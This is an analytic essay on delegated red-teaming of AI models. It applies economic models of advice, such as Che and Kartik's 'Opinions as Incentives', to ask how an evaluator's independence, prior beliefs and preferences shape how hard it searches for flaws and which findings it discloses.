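# Does an evaluator's independence or prior belief change what delegated red-teaming finds?

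## Delegated red-teaming and the points at which flaws go unreported

Red-teaming is an adversarial search for flaws in a system. Testers act as an attacker or a reckless user might, try to make the system fail, and record how they did it. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for staff who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security specialists later borrowed it (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). The White House's 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A red team working on a chatbot might spend a week trying to make it give the recipe for a poison or leak someone's private data.

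*CART* (2026) describes a benchmark as a routine in which the tester submits a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers and stops. Anyone can then compare two models' scores. A red-teamer instead uses each answer to choose the next question, which makes the results somewhat less comparable.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, uses illustrative rates to compare the evidence from a benchmark with that from an adaptive search. In its example, an unsafe model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. A benchmark run of 520 prompts with no failures is then 0.77 times as likely to come from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one, which is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. The adaptive search succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones.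 If it fails to break a model, that single result is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no failures. This advantage disappears if the search breaks safe and unsafe models equally often.

### Who tests and who decides

In delegated red-teaming, an evaluator searches a system for flaws and a decision maker acts on the findings. The evaluator may be a person or an organisation. The decision maker may be a regulator, a customer, the public or the developer, which is the organisation that built the system.

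The developer of an AI model usually tests it, fixes it, tests it again and then decides whether to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the company competes on speed and market position while deciding whether its own product is too risky to ship.

Developers have reasons to let outsiders test their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies, lists confirmation of safety claims, independence of method and added expertise. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, gave the more practical reason that AI systems reach about a billion people in tens of languages, and an internal team probably lacks a fluent speaker of each. People in the field classify evaluators by their distance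 from the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), for example, distinguishes first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent) evaluators. These labels don't cover what the evaluator believes about the system, which may matter as much as the distance.

### Four steps from a flaw to a report

Suppose a model has a serious flaw. The decision maker hears of it only if the evaluator looks in the right place, works hard enough there to trigger it, recognises it, and reports it. The chance of a report is the product of the four:

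P(report) = P(right place) × P(enough effort) × P(recognition) × P(disclosure)

Each term is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so the terms can be multiplied even if the steps are related.

In the red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024, some evaluators with little time kept returning to one risk area because they could easily elicit harmful output there. They may not have tested areas that take longer to attack.

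The brief also affects what red-teaming finds, and the evaluator does not always write it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one AI attacker 45 versions of red-teaming instructions and ran its attacks against five models, producing 20,812 usable attempts. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. Instructions with worked examples were associated with a success rate of 21.7 per cent, against 14.4 per cent without. This comparison is weaker, because the examples came with source templates that also differed in other ways. The attacker was a language model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to people. Even so, a developer who writes the brief for an outside evaluator has some control over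 what the evaluator finds.

Effort matters because many flaws show up rarely. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts of the right kind, an evaluator who makes 100 such attempts has just under a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and one who makes 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

Flaws are hard to recognize because people disagree about what counts as one. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues classified in 2024, 69 dealt with dangers that people define differently, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with dangers that nobody disputes, such as a leak of private information. Using a model as the judge does not solve this problem, since the *CART* experiments indicate that models good at generating attacks are not necessarily reliable judges of the answers.

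An evaluator who finds a flaw then has to tell someone. According to Longpre, users, journalists and researchers who find a flaw in an AI system tend to keep quiet because they don't know where or how to report it, email one company, or post about it on social media. An email to the company counts as a report if the developer is the decision maker, but not if the public is.

In an invented example, the four steps have probabilities of 0.5 for looking in the right place, 0.8 for effort, 0.9 for recognition and 0.7 for disclosure. The product is 0.252, so the decision maker learns of the flaw about one time in four, although no single step looks alarming. Perfect effort would raise that chance only to 0.315 and perfect recognition only to 0.28, while always looking in the right place would double it to 0.504. If a restrictive contract cut disclosure to 0.1, the chance of a report would drop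 to 0.036, and perfect effort would raise it only to 0.045. A developer could then spend heavily on longer engagements and learn almost nothing more.

### Hidden effort and hard evidence

The decision maker sees very little of this chain. Hidden effort is search work that the decision maker cannot observe and so cannot directly pay for, a problem economists call moral hazard. A contract can specify forty hours of an expert's time but not how curiously the expert searches. An evaluator who replays last year's attacks and one who invents new ones may both submit a clean report, meaning one that states no serious flaw was found. The decision maker can check only indirectly, for instance by sending someone else to repeat the measurement unannounced (a back-check) or by deliberately putting a flaw into the system to see whether the evaluator catches it (a planted flaw).

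An evaluator who discovers a flaw can prove it to a sceptic with hard evidence, which is a finding that the evaluator can withhold but cannot fake, such as a transcript that anyone with access to the model can reproduce. If the evaluator claims that there is no flaw, the sceptic has to trust the search. Hard evidence doesn't help with the last of the four steps, because the evaluator can still withhold it.

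### Belief, interest, skill and payer

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting a company's tests of its own models. The staff may all share the same assumptions, and they may be under pressure to approve a release on schedule. These are problems of belief and interest respectively, and an outside evaluator can solve either one without solving the other.

A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the system's possible flaws before the search. The evaluator and the decision maker have a prior difference when their priors differ but they would want the same decision if they knew the truth. If both agree that releasing a flawed model is nine times as bad as delaying a sound one, each should favour delay when they put the chance of a flaw above 10 per cent. A developer who puts it at 5 per cent will release, while an evaluator who puts it at 40 per cent would delay.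 A reproducible transcript of the flaw would settle their disagreement.

The developer and the evaluator would still disagree about the release after a clean report. If both accept the one-in-four chance, from the example above, that the search would report the flaw if it existed, and both ignore false alarms, a clean report lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that the flaw exists from 5 per cent to about 4, and the evaluator's from 40 to about 33. To lower the evaluator's estimate to 10 per cent, the search would need about an 83 per cent chance of reporting the flaw if it existed.

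Two parties have a preference difference when they want different things done even though both know the truth. A customer may want a model withdrawn over a fault that its developer would be happy to ship, and reading the same transcripts would not settle their disagreement. They have a skill difference when one is better at finding or recognising flaws, given the same beliefs and effort. A virologist may see at once that a model's laboratory advice would work, while a programmer may not understand the advice.

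Independence is freedom from the developer's money, ownership, hiring, access decisions and editorial control, and an evaluator can have some of these freedoms without the others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in 2026 METR's disclosure that its access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

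Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set a stricter standard for independence, which also requires the evaluator to have the means to run and repeat its tests and to keep going over time. They examined twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa and found that teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing, data, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. They are right that resources matter, but an evaluator can have resources and still lack freedom. For example, a laboratory owned by the developer may have all the computing it wants but no right to publish.

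We can separate these differences by imagining four equally skilled evaluators of the same model. The developer's own prior is 5 per cent.

| Evaluator | Does the developer pay? | Prior chance of a serious flaw | Wants a sound model released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic contractor | Yes | 5% | Yes |
| Optimistic academic | No | 5% | Yes |
| Paid pessimist | Yes | 40% | Yes |
| Competitor | No | 5% | No |

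The contractor and the academic differ only in who pays. If the academic reports more flaws, money is the likely reason. The contractor may have started to care about getting the next contract, in which case payment has created a difference in preferences that was not there before. But the academic's independence does not change where the academic thinks to look, and two optimists may well overlook the same part of the system.

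The same party pays the contractor and the pessimist, but their beliefs differ. The pessimist may search harder in the hope of changing the developer's mind (the persuasion motive), but may also report less. If disagreement raised effort from 0.8 to 0.95 and cut disclosure from 0.7 to 0.5, the chance of a report in the earlier example would fall from 0.25 to 0.21.

The competitor takes no money from the developer and has the same prior, but it wants the release stopped even if the model is sound. Hard evidence limits the harm it can do, because it cannot invent a transcript that others can reproduce. The competitor can still search only where embarrassing results are likely and present a trivial flaw as a serious one.

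Real comparisons rarely change only one factor. A developer that replaces its usual contractor with an outspoken academic critic changes both who pays the evaluator and what the evaluator already believes, and very likely the evaluator's skill as well. If the critic then finds more flaws, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

### What published exercises disclose

Sorting out such cases would require records of who searched, for how long, at what cost and with what instructions. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues looked for these records in six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two of Anthropic's on its Claude models, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They could use only what companies had published, so the six are not a representative sample of the industry.

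The red teams in the six cases were made up of handpicked experts, crowds from online work platforms or a live event, or language models attacking other models. Resources varied with the type of team. Crowd evaluators spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while in two of the cases red-teaming continued for six to seven months before release. The organisers usually disclosed what crowdworkers earned but gave no such details for experts or language models, and they did not publish the complete monetary cost in any of the six cases. A reader therefore cannot work out how much it cost to find a flaw, or whether one team found more than another because it was better or because it had more time.

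All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against release. Feffer and colleagues suggested that internal teams may never recommend blocking a model because of conflicts of interest, and that external teams might recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it. The six cases are consistent with this explanation, but it is also possible that the developers could repair the flaws.

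The range of evaluators has widened since. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise in late 2024 whose online qualifier was open to any resident aged 18 or over, and a Singapore-led challenge on bias across nine countries. Automation has also spread, and 190 of the 228 exercises and methods in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues were automated. Ten governments and regional bodies now belong to a network on AI measurement, which issued best-practice guidance in July 2026. According to NAAIMES (2026), the network regards third-party evaluators as crucial. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

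Disclosure has improved in places. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that calls for them to state their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed in one such statement, reported by NPR, that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. The standard describes 20 or more as often necessary. Readers of SecureBio's findings can at least take the short testing time into account, whereas they had no such figure for most of the expert teams in the 2024 cases.

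It is still harder to find out how red-teamers are paid and what they are told to do. Brundage and colleagues note that developers grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public. The 2026 review of instructions found that some teams publish their full prompts, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that US states have begun to legislate on independent verification. California set up a scheme in September 2026 for designating independent verifiers but does not require developers to use them, while Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

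## Whether an evaluator who disagrees searches harder and reports less

The paid pessimist in the table above may search harder than a like-minded evaluator and report less. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows when an adviser with a different opinion does this, and whether the person taking the advice benefits. Che and Kartik had cabinets, courts and scientific controversies in mind, but their model fits red-teaming if the evaluator is the adviser and the developer takes the advice.

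### The model

Let ω be the true danger of an AI system, on a scale where zero is the developer's best guess and higher numbers are worse. The developer chooses a, the strictness of the safeguards. Both the developer and the evaluator want a to match ω, because weak safeguards let harm through and needlessly strict ones make the product less useful. Each suffers a loss of (a − ω)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

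Neither the developer nor the evaluator knows ω. The developer's prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀². The evaluator's prior has the same variance but mean µ. If µ is positive, the evaluator thinks the system is more dangerous than the developer does. Each knows what the other believes, and neither revises their own belief in response.

Che and Kartik let the evaluator choose how hard to search and represent this effort by p, the probability that the search produces a result. Effort lowers the evaluator's utility by c(p), which rises at an increasing rate with p. A successful search yields s, which equals ω plus a random error with variance σ₁². The developer cannot observe p, and no payment depends on effort or findings, so the evaluator searches only because it cares which safeguards the developer will choose. Because s is hard evidence, the evaluator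 can hide it only by claiming that the search found nothing.

### What the evaluator gains when everyone sees the result

In the simplest case, the developer sees everything the search finds, perhaps because the evaluator works on the developer's machines. After a result s, someone whose prior centres on m estimates ρs + (1 − ρ)m, where ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²) is the appropriate weight on the result. The developer (m = 0) therefore sets a = ρs, while the evaluator (m = µ) would have chosen ρs + (1 − ρ)µ. Seeing the result reduces their disagreement from µ to (1 − ρ)µ.

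If the search fails, the developer sets a = 0. The evaluator, who believes the danger lies around µ, expects this to cost σ₀² + µ². If the search succeeds, the evaluator expects a loss of (1 − ρ)σ₀² + ((1 − ρ)µ)². Subtracting one from the other gives the value of a result to the evaluator:

gain = ρσ₀² + [µ² − ((1 − ρ)µ)²]

The term ρσ₀² is the reduction in uncertainty, which is worth the same to every evaluator. The bracketed expression is the persuasion motive, which is zero for a like-minded evaluator and grows with the square of the distance between the two opinions.

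Suppose both variances are 1, so that ρ = 0.5, and the cost of effort is p². The gain is then 0.5 + 0.75µ². The evaluator raises effort until the marginal cost, 2p, equals the gain, which gives p = 0.25 + 0.375µ².

| Distance µ | Expected loss without a result | Expected loss with a result | Gain | Effort p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
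| 1 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

An evaluator whose best guess lies one standard deviation above the developer's is thus two and a half times as likely to find something as an equally skilled evaluator who agrees with the developer. The formula stops working at a distance of about 1.4, where p reaches 1. Che and Kartik avoid this by assuming a cost that becomes prohibitive when p reaches some ceiling below 1.

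The evaluator expects a result to move the developer's belief from 0 to ρµ on average. The developer expects no change in its own belief and thinks the evidence will move the evaluator toward its view, and both expectations follow correctly from their priors.

This does not depend on bell curves. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show roughly that when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other closer to their own prior. In the earlier example, the developer starts at 5 per cent and the evaluator at 40 per cent. If a search would report an existing flaw one time in four, the evaluator expects the developer's estimate to average about 13 per cent afterwards. If it would do so four times in five, the evaluator expects about 33 per cent. The developer expects its own estimate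 to average 5 per cent in both cases.

### Why a different preference has less effect than a different belief

An evaluator might share the developer's estimate of the danger and still want stricter safeguards. Let b be the extra strictness, so that the evaluator wants a = ω + b. The evaluator's expected loss is σ₀² + b² without a result and (1 − ρ)σ₀² + b² with one, so a result reduces the loss by ρσ₀² whatever the value of b. With a public result, effort in the numerical example stays at 0.25 whether b is 0, 0.5 or 5, because this evaluator has no reason to expect the evidence to lead to stricter safeguards.

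A preference does matter in combination with a belief. The gain then has a further term, 2ρbµ, which equals bµ in the example. Suppose an evaluator wants safeguards 0.5 stricter than the developer does at any level of danger. If this evaluator also thinks the danger is 0.5 higher than the developer does, effort rises to 0.47. Che and Kartik call this evaluator a zealot. If the evaluator instead thinks the danger is 0.5 lower, effort falls to 0.22, which is below a like-minded evaluator's effort. This "skeptic" is already content with the developer's safeguards and expects the developer to loosen them in response to evidence.

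The two differences can also offset each other. An evaluator with µ = 1 and b = −0.5 thinks the system is much more dangerous than the developer does but is more willing to tolerate danger. After any result, the evaluator and developer want the same safeguards, so the evaluator has no reason to withhold findings. The evaluator still exerts effort of 0.375, compared with 0.25 for a like-minded evaluator. Che and Kartik prove that the developer does better with such an evaluator than with a like-minded one. I suspect few red-teamers are both very alarmed and very tolerant of danger, so this is hard to use as a hiring rule.

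### What the evaluator keeps back

Now suppose the developer sees only what the evaluator chooses to show. An evaluator at µ = 0.5 finds s = −0.5, a mildly reassuring result. If the evaluator shows it, the developer will relax the safeguards to −0.25. Given the same evidence, the evaluator would leave them at 0. The evaluator withholds the result because that keeps the safeguards close to 0.

The evaluator does show a strongly reassuring result. If s = −2, even the pessimistic evaluator wants the safeguards down at −0.75. Showing the result brings them to −1, much closer to −0.75 than staying silent would. The evaluator also shows anything alarming. So in Che and Kartik's model, when the evaluator thinks the system is more dangerous than the developer does, the evaluator withholds only the moderately reassuring results.

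The developer can infer that a silent evaluator either found nothing or is withholding a moderately reassuring result. It therefore treats silence as slightly good news and relaxes the safeguards a little. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. An evaluator who found nothing does not want the safeguards relaxed but cannot prove that the search failed.

The evaluator can protect itself from the developer's response to silence only by having a result to show, so it searches harder than when results are public. If a₀ is the level of safeguards the developer chooses after silence, this motive adds at least a₀² − 2a₀µ to the gain from a result. When µ is positive, a₀ is negative, so both terms increase the gain.

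The size of these effects depends on what each side expects of the other. For µ = 0.5, and assuming that the cost of effort rises steeply before p reaches 0.9, each side's expectations match the other's behaviour when p is about 0.37, compared with 0.34 when the result is public. The evaluator withholds results between roughly −1.07 and −0.07, and the developer sets the safeguards at about −0.035 if the evaluator reports nothing. The developer expects the evaluator to withhold about a quarter of the results it finds, and puts the chance that an evaluator who reports nothing is hiding a result at about 13 per cent.

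All of this reverses if the evaluator is the optimist. A contractor who thinks a model is safer than a sceptical regulator does has a reason to withhold moderately alarming results, so the regulator should treat silence as a bad sign. The two cases are mathematically symmetric but differ in harm. If releasing a flawed model is nine times as bad as delaying a sound one, a decision maker should worry more about an optimist's silence than a pessimist's.

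An evaluator whose preferences differ from the developer's also withholds results. After any given result, a belief difference of µ and a preference difference of (1 − ρ)µ create the same gap between the safeguards the evaluator wants and those the developer wants. If the developer expects equal effort from both kinds of evaluator, they hide the same results. The evaluator with the preference difference therefore also has a reason to search, because it wants to avoid what the developer would infer from silence, but it has no persuasion motive.

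### How much disagreement is best

If the evaluator's effort were fixed, the developer should hire someone like-minded, who hides nothing (Che and Kartik's Proposition 2). Disagreement helps the developer only because it makes the evaluator search harder.

Proposition 4 states that a developer who can choose among evaluators with a wide range of opinions does strictly better with some disagreement than with none. This is because the harm from disagreement shrinks faster than the benefit as the distance between their opinions gets small. The benefit comes from the persuasion motive, which is proportional to µ². The harm comes from withheld results. Their range has a width proportional to µ, and the error from each is at most proportional to µ², so the harm is roughly proportional to µ³. Halving a small distance therefore cuts the benefit to a quarter and the harm to about an eighth, so the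 benefit exceeds the harm when the distance is small enough.

In the example, the developer's expected loss is 0.875 with a like-minded evaluator. At µ = 0.5, the evaluator's additional effort lowers the loss by 0.058, but withholding raises it by about 0.008, which cancels about a seventh of the benefit. The resulting loss is about 0.825.

No such result holds for a small preference difference, because the extra effort it produces and the information it loses are of the same order, so either can be larger. In Che and Kartik's numerical example (σ₀² = 0.5, σ₁² = 1), the developer becomes worse off as the preference difference b moves away from zero, and does better than with a like-minded evaluator only once b exceeds about 1.4.

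In the simple model with public results, a developer should find the most alarmed critic available. When results are private, Proposition 4 does not determine the best distance. Withholding grows with distance, while effort eventually reaches its ceiling. At µ = 1 in the private version of the example, effort already rises to whatever ceiling the cost imposes, so a more distant evaluator can add very little search.

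Che and Kartik give another reason for moderation, which seems more important in practice. A developer may disregard results that are far from what it already believes, either from confirmation bias or because it reasons that a very surprising result probably comes from an incompetent evaluator. An evaluator with extreme views expects more of the evidence to surprise the developer, and so expects to be ignored more often. The more an evaluator disagrees, the more this weakens its motive to search. Some disagreement is still better than none, provided that the bias or the doubt about competence is not too strong.

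Evaluators who disagree more with the developer work harder and like the developer's decisions less, so the developer may have to offer them a higher fixed fee to accept the job. Che and Kartik show that, when results are public or perfectly accurate, some disagreement is still worth the fee if the developer cares more about the decision, relative to money, than the evaluator does, or if an evaluator close to the developer's view expects a replacement to be even closer.

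### Letting the evaluator decide

In Che and Kartik's model, if a developer or regulator tries to strengthen an outside evaluator by letting it make the decision, the evaluator searches less.

At µ = 1, an evaluator without authority expects a loss of 2 if the search fails, because the developer will then set the safeguards at 0. An evaluator with authority could set them at 1 even without evidence, and would expect a loss of only 1. If the search succeeds, authority lets the evaluator interpret the result without being overruled, which lowers the loss from 0.75 to 0.5. Because authority reduces the loss by 1 after a failed search but by only 0.25 after a successful one, the gain from searching drops from 1.25 to 0.5. Effort drops from 0.625 to 0.25, the same level as a like-minded evaluator's.

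Aghion and Tirole argued in 1997 that giving an agent authority encourages the agent to become informed. Che and Kartik attribute their different result to what happens when nobody learns anything. In the earlier model, both sides then want the same thing, so it doesn't matter who has authority. But a developer and a pessimistic evaluator want different things when a red-teaming search finds nothing, so who decides matters a great deal.

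In Proposition 6, the developer can search too, and both see whatever either finds. Delegating the decision lowers the evaluator's effort and raises the developer's, since the developer now has to persuade the evaluator. The developer is still worse off, so it should keep the decision. In Proposition 7, the results are private and the developer can choose the evaluator. If it delegates, it should pick someone like-minded, but it does better to keep the decision and pick someone who disagrees slightly. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, similarly find that taking advice from a biased expert may often work better than letting the expert decide.

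The example from the previous section shows the same thing when the release decision is yes or no. An evaluator who puts the chance of a serious flaw at 40 per cent, and would delay release above 10 per cent, can block the model without searching if given a veto. Searching could change that decision only if it had at least about an 83 per cent chance of reporting a flaw that exists, so a short search is pointless to this evaluator. Without a veto, the evaluator has to find the flaw to stop the release.

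These propositions support leaving release decisions with developers less strongly than they may seem to. They measure success by the developer's own prior and assume that the developer wants the right decision. If the developer would release the model whatever the truth, a harder search does the public little good. Che and Kartik also compared only full delegation with none, so they did not consider arrangements such as a right to demand a thirty-day delay. In some delegation models, disagreement helps. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) cites a 2024 model by Ilinov and others in which an agent with a different prior gathers more information through another mechanism.

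### Whether red-teaming fits the assumptions

The developer can judge how much to discount an evaluator's silence only if it knows which way the evaluator leans. An outspoken critic has usually published enough to make this clear, but a contractor may never have stated its prior and has a reason to seem agreeable before signing a contract. The developer could, however, benefit from hiding its own view. Che and Kartik suggest that a devil's advocate can get more effort from an opponent who does not know the advocate's real view. A developer that claims more confidence in its model than it has might therefore get evaluators to search harder, though they would notice if it did this often.

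A transcript of a successful attack fits the model's assumption of hard evidence well, but a reassuring result does not. In the model, the evaluator can prove that the system is safer than the developer thought. In red-teaming, a reassuring result is usually a long list of failed attacks, which proves only that those attacks failed. The pessimist can write less about it without hiding it. Evaluators can also shape hard evidence without faking it, for example by showing one alarming transcript and leaving out the 999 harmless ones. Che and Kartik consider a version in which the evaluator can distort results at a cost, and distortion is harder when the evidence is precise. Their main effects still hold, because an evaluator who expects the developer to be suspicious has a reason to produce more precise evidence.

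A contracted evaluator may not be free to stay silent, because the contract will normally require a report. The equivalent of silence is then a clean or vague report. A developer that requires the full log of attempts comes closer to the public version of the model, in which the evaluator still wants to persuade but cannot withhold results. The developer would lose the extra effort that comes from fear that silence will be read badly, but this loss seems small, since effort in the example falls only from 0.37 to 0.34.

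The assumption most likely to fail is that the evaluator cares what the developer does. Suppose the evaluator gives the decision only a tenth of the weight in the example. Effort when the result is public is then 0.025 + 0.0375µ², and moving from agreement to a distance of 1 raises it by less than 4 percentage points. Pessimism will not make a contractor search harder if they work by the hour and never think about the release. Paying for results is another way to motivate that contractor, but it has its own difficulties, which a later section discusses.

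Even an evaluator who cares can persuade the developer only if the decision is still open. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 led to a decision against release, and an evaluator who knows this may expect little from another discovery. The evaluator may still be motivated to search if findings can change something short of release, such as a filter or the list of customers with access.

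Che and Kartik gave every adviser the same ability to test whether disagreement alone has value. Real pessimists may have become pessimists by finding flaws, in which case they are also better at finding them, but they are just as likely to be commentators with strong views and no experience of breaking a model. Che and Kartik also treat search as a single quantity, although an evaluator with a different prior will search different parts of the system.

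A developer with several critics should not expect each to search as hard as they would alone. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) finds that when experts can conceal what they learn and their payoffs change linearly with the decision maker's belief, each expert searches less if they expect the others to search more. This holds whether the experts are on the same side or on opposite sides.

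The sharp contrast between belief and preference depends partly on the developer being able to choose any level of safeguards, but a release decision is often yes or no. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a flaw at 5 per cent and will release unless someone proves there is one, and an evaluator's search would certainly find it. If releasing a flawed model is nine times as bad as delaying a sound one, the search is worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 to a like-minded evaluator and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to the pessimist, who puts the chance at 40 per cent. The search is also worth 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 to an evaluator who shares the 5 per cent prior but thinks a flawed release is 72 times as bad as a delay. The persuasion motive remains, but a strong preference now has the same effect on effort as a pessimistic belief.

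Che and Kartik acknowledge related models with only two options. In a jury model by Gerardi and Yariv (2007), the best juror to appoint is typically one with an extreme preference against the decision maker's initial leaning, because new information can only help that juror or leave an unfavourable default in place. Dur and Swank (2005), by contrast, find that a moderate adviser values information more than a biased one does. I would therefore not rely on the rule that preferences leave effort unchanged when a developer is deciding only whether to release.

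### Contrarians, conformists and people who avoid conflict

*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) studies this kind of opposition. A contrarian adviser's preference runs against what the decision maker would choose on current information, while a conformist's runs the same way. In red-teaming, the closest match to the contrarian is the competitor who wants the release stopped.

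Whether the conformist or the contrarian is better depends on what there is to learn. When the possible states are spread symmetrically and the expert already knows everything or can easily learn fine detail, the conformist is better if the states cluster around one middle value, and the contrarian is better if the states form two separate clusters. The average rudeness of a chatbot's answers may be an example of the first case. Whether a model can supply the missing step in making a pathogen is probably closer to the second, since it either can or cannot. If the expert can acquire only coarse information, the contrarian acquires more on average and is better. When information is verifiable, Evans and Reiche find that the contrarian has less incentive to hide unfavourable evidence and is again better.

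This is more encouraging about differences in preferences than Che and Kartik's work, where a small difference need not help. Red teams often do work with coarse, verifiable findings, so there is a case for letting a competitor attack the model as long as others can reproduce the transcripts. But this argument concerns preferences, and we can infer little from it about whether a developer should look for an evaluator with a different prior.

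Other evaluators dislike disagreeing with the client. Khalmetski and colleagues model a sender of information who wants the receiver to think they agree. The sender shows a result only if the disagreement it reveals is small enough. What the sender hides then depends on confidence as well as opinion, because people who are less sure of their priors change their beliefs more in response to evidence.

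Suppose the developer's prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator's has mean 1 and variance 2, so the evaluator is more worried but less sure. The error in the result has variance 1. After a result s, the developer's estimate is s/2 and the evaluator's is 2s/3 + 1/3. These estimates are equal at s = −2, a reassuring result, and move further apart as results become more alarming. At s = 4, they are as far apart as they were before the search. An evaluator who wants to avoid friction reports the reassuring result but hides alarming ones past some point above 4. The developer most needs to see those results, although they are rare under its prior, which puts a result of 4 nearly three standard deviations above the expected result.

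If the evaluator is more confident than the developer, with a variance of 0.5, the two agree at s = 4. The evaluator then shows alarming results and hides strongly reassuring ones. More generally, Khalmetski and colleagues find that disclosure favours results close to the prior of whichever side is more confident. An unsure junior evaluator facing a confident developer is therefore a worse choice than a confident critic, even if both evaluators hold the same opinion about the danger.

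Khalmetski and colleagues compare their results with Che and Kartik's. When the sender dislikes visible disagreement, the receiver learns more from senders whose opinions are further from its own and whose confidence is similar. When the sender cares about the decision, as in Che and Kartik, the receiver learns more from senders whose opinions are closer and whose confidence differs. These comparisons concern disclosure alone, since Khalmetski and colleagues' main model leaves out effort. To interpret a disagreeing evaluator's report, a developer would have to know which motive the evaluator has, and the evaluator may well have both.

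Conflict-averse senders also prefer to talk to people who already share their opinion. If such evaluators choose their clients, they will tend to pick developers who agree with them, and those developers will learn less than they would from the evaluators who disagreed and avoided them. Assigning evaluators to developers would prevent this.

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes how a manager who cannot measure a subordinate's work directly may judge it by comparing the subordinate's report with the manager's own impression. The subordinate then has a reason to guess what the manager thinks and report that. Larger rewards for apparently good work make the problem worse, because they also reward guessing. A developer who renews contracts with evaluators whose conclusions "sound right" would create the same incentive, and an evaluator who privately disagreed would not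 search harder or argue the point.

Prendergast's problem is most serious for opinions, such as a judgement that the overall risk is acceptable. An evaluator with a reproducible transcript can show that the work was good whether or not it matches the developer's prior impression. The persuasion motive should therefore be more reliable when evaluators look for specific failures than when they write general assessments of safety.

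### Laboratory evidence

No published laboratory experiment seems to have tested Che and Kartik's full model, with both hidden effort and the option of withholding results. RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists works that cite the working-paper version, *Opinion as Incentives*. Most are further theory, and none has a title that indicates such a test. Che and Kartik mention a simple regression in which the majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent. They take this as consistent with persuasion, but length is a crude measure of effort, and difficult cases could produce both more dissent and longer opinions.

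The nearest experiment, in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026), examines when people want a group to obtain information before it votes. In the paper's introductory example, Jane must choose between a status quo that pays 0 and a change that pays −1 or 6 with equal probability. Deciding alone, she would choose the change, and would pay 0.5 to learn its payoff first, because the information saves her a loss of 1 half the time.

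If Jane is in a group with two people who would vote for the status quo without information, but at least one of them would vote with her once the truth is known, information is now worth 3 to her, because without it she would miss the payoff of 6 half the time. If the other two instead agree with her beforehand and would outvote her after bad news, information is worth nothing to her. Disagreement therefore raises the value of information when it comes before the evidence, but lowers that value when it comes after.

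Figueroa and colleagues tested this with 159 students at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. Each student played four rounds in a group with two computer players that voted for their own payoffs, and received 10 tokens, worth about $2.50, in each round. In the first round, the computer players had the same payoffs as the student, so the experimenters could measure what the information was worth to the student alone, using 11 prices from −0.5 to 3 tokens. In each later round, each computer player had an even chance of having the student's payoffs or a different set, and the experimenters asked whether the student would still buy the information at the personal price found in the first round. The students knew how each kind of player would vote, but not which kind they faced.

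When the information could change the student's own preferred choice, students were more willing to buy it if there was more disagreement beforehand and less willing if there was more afterwards. The results were inconclusive when the information could not change their choice.

The pattern resembles Che and Kartik's persuasion term, µ² − ((1 − ρ)µ)², in which the gain rises with disagreement before the result and falls with disagreement after it. It suggests that people can respond to both, at least in a simple setting where they can work out how likely the others are to vote each way. But the disagreement in the experiment came from different payoffs rather than different beliefs. The students also bought the information openly at a stated price, and everyone in the group saw it, so no one could shirk a search or hide the result.

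## Where different evaluators look, and how much their findings overlap

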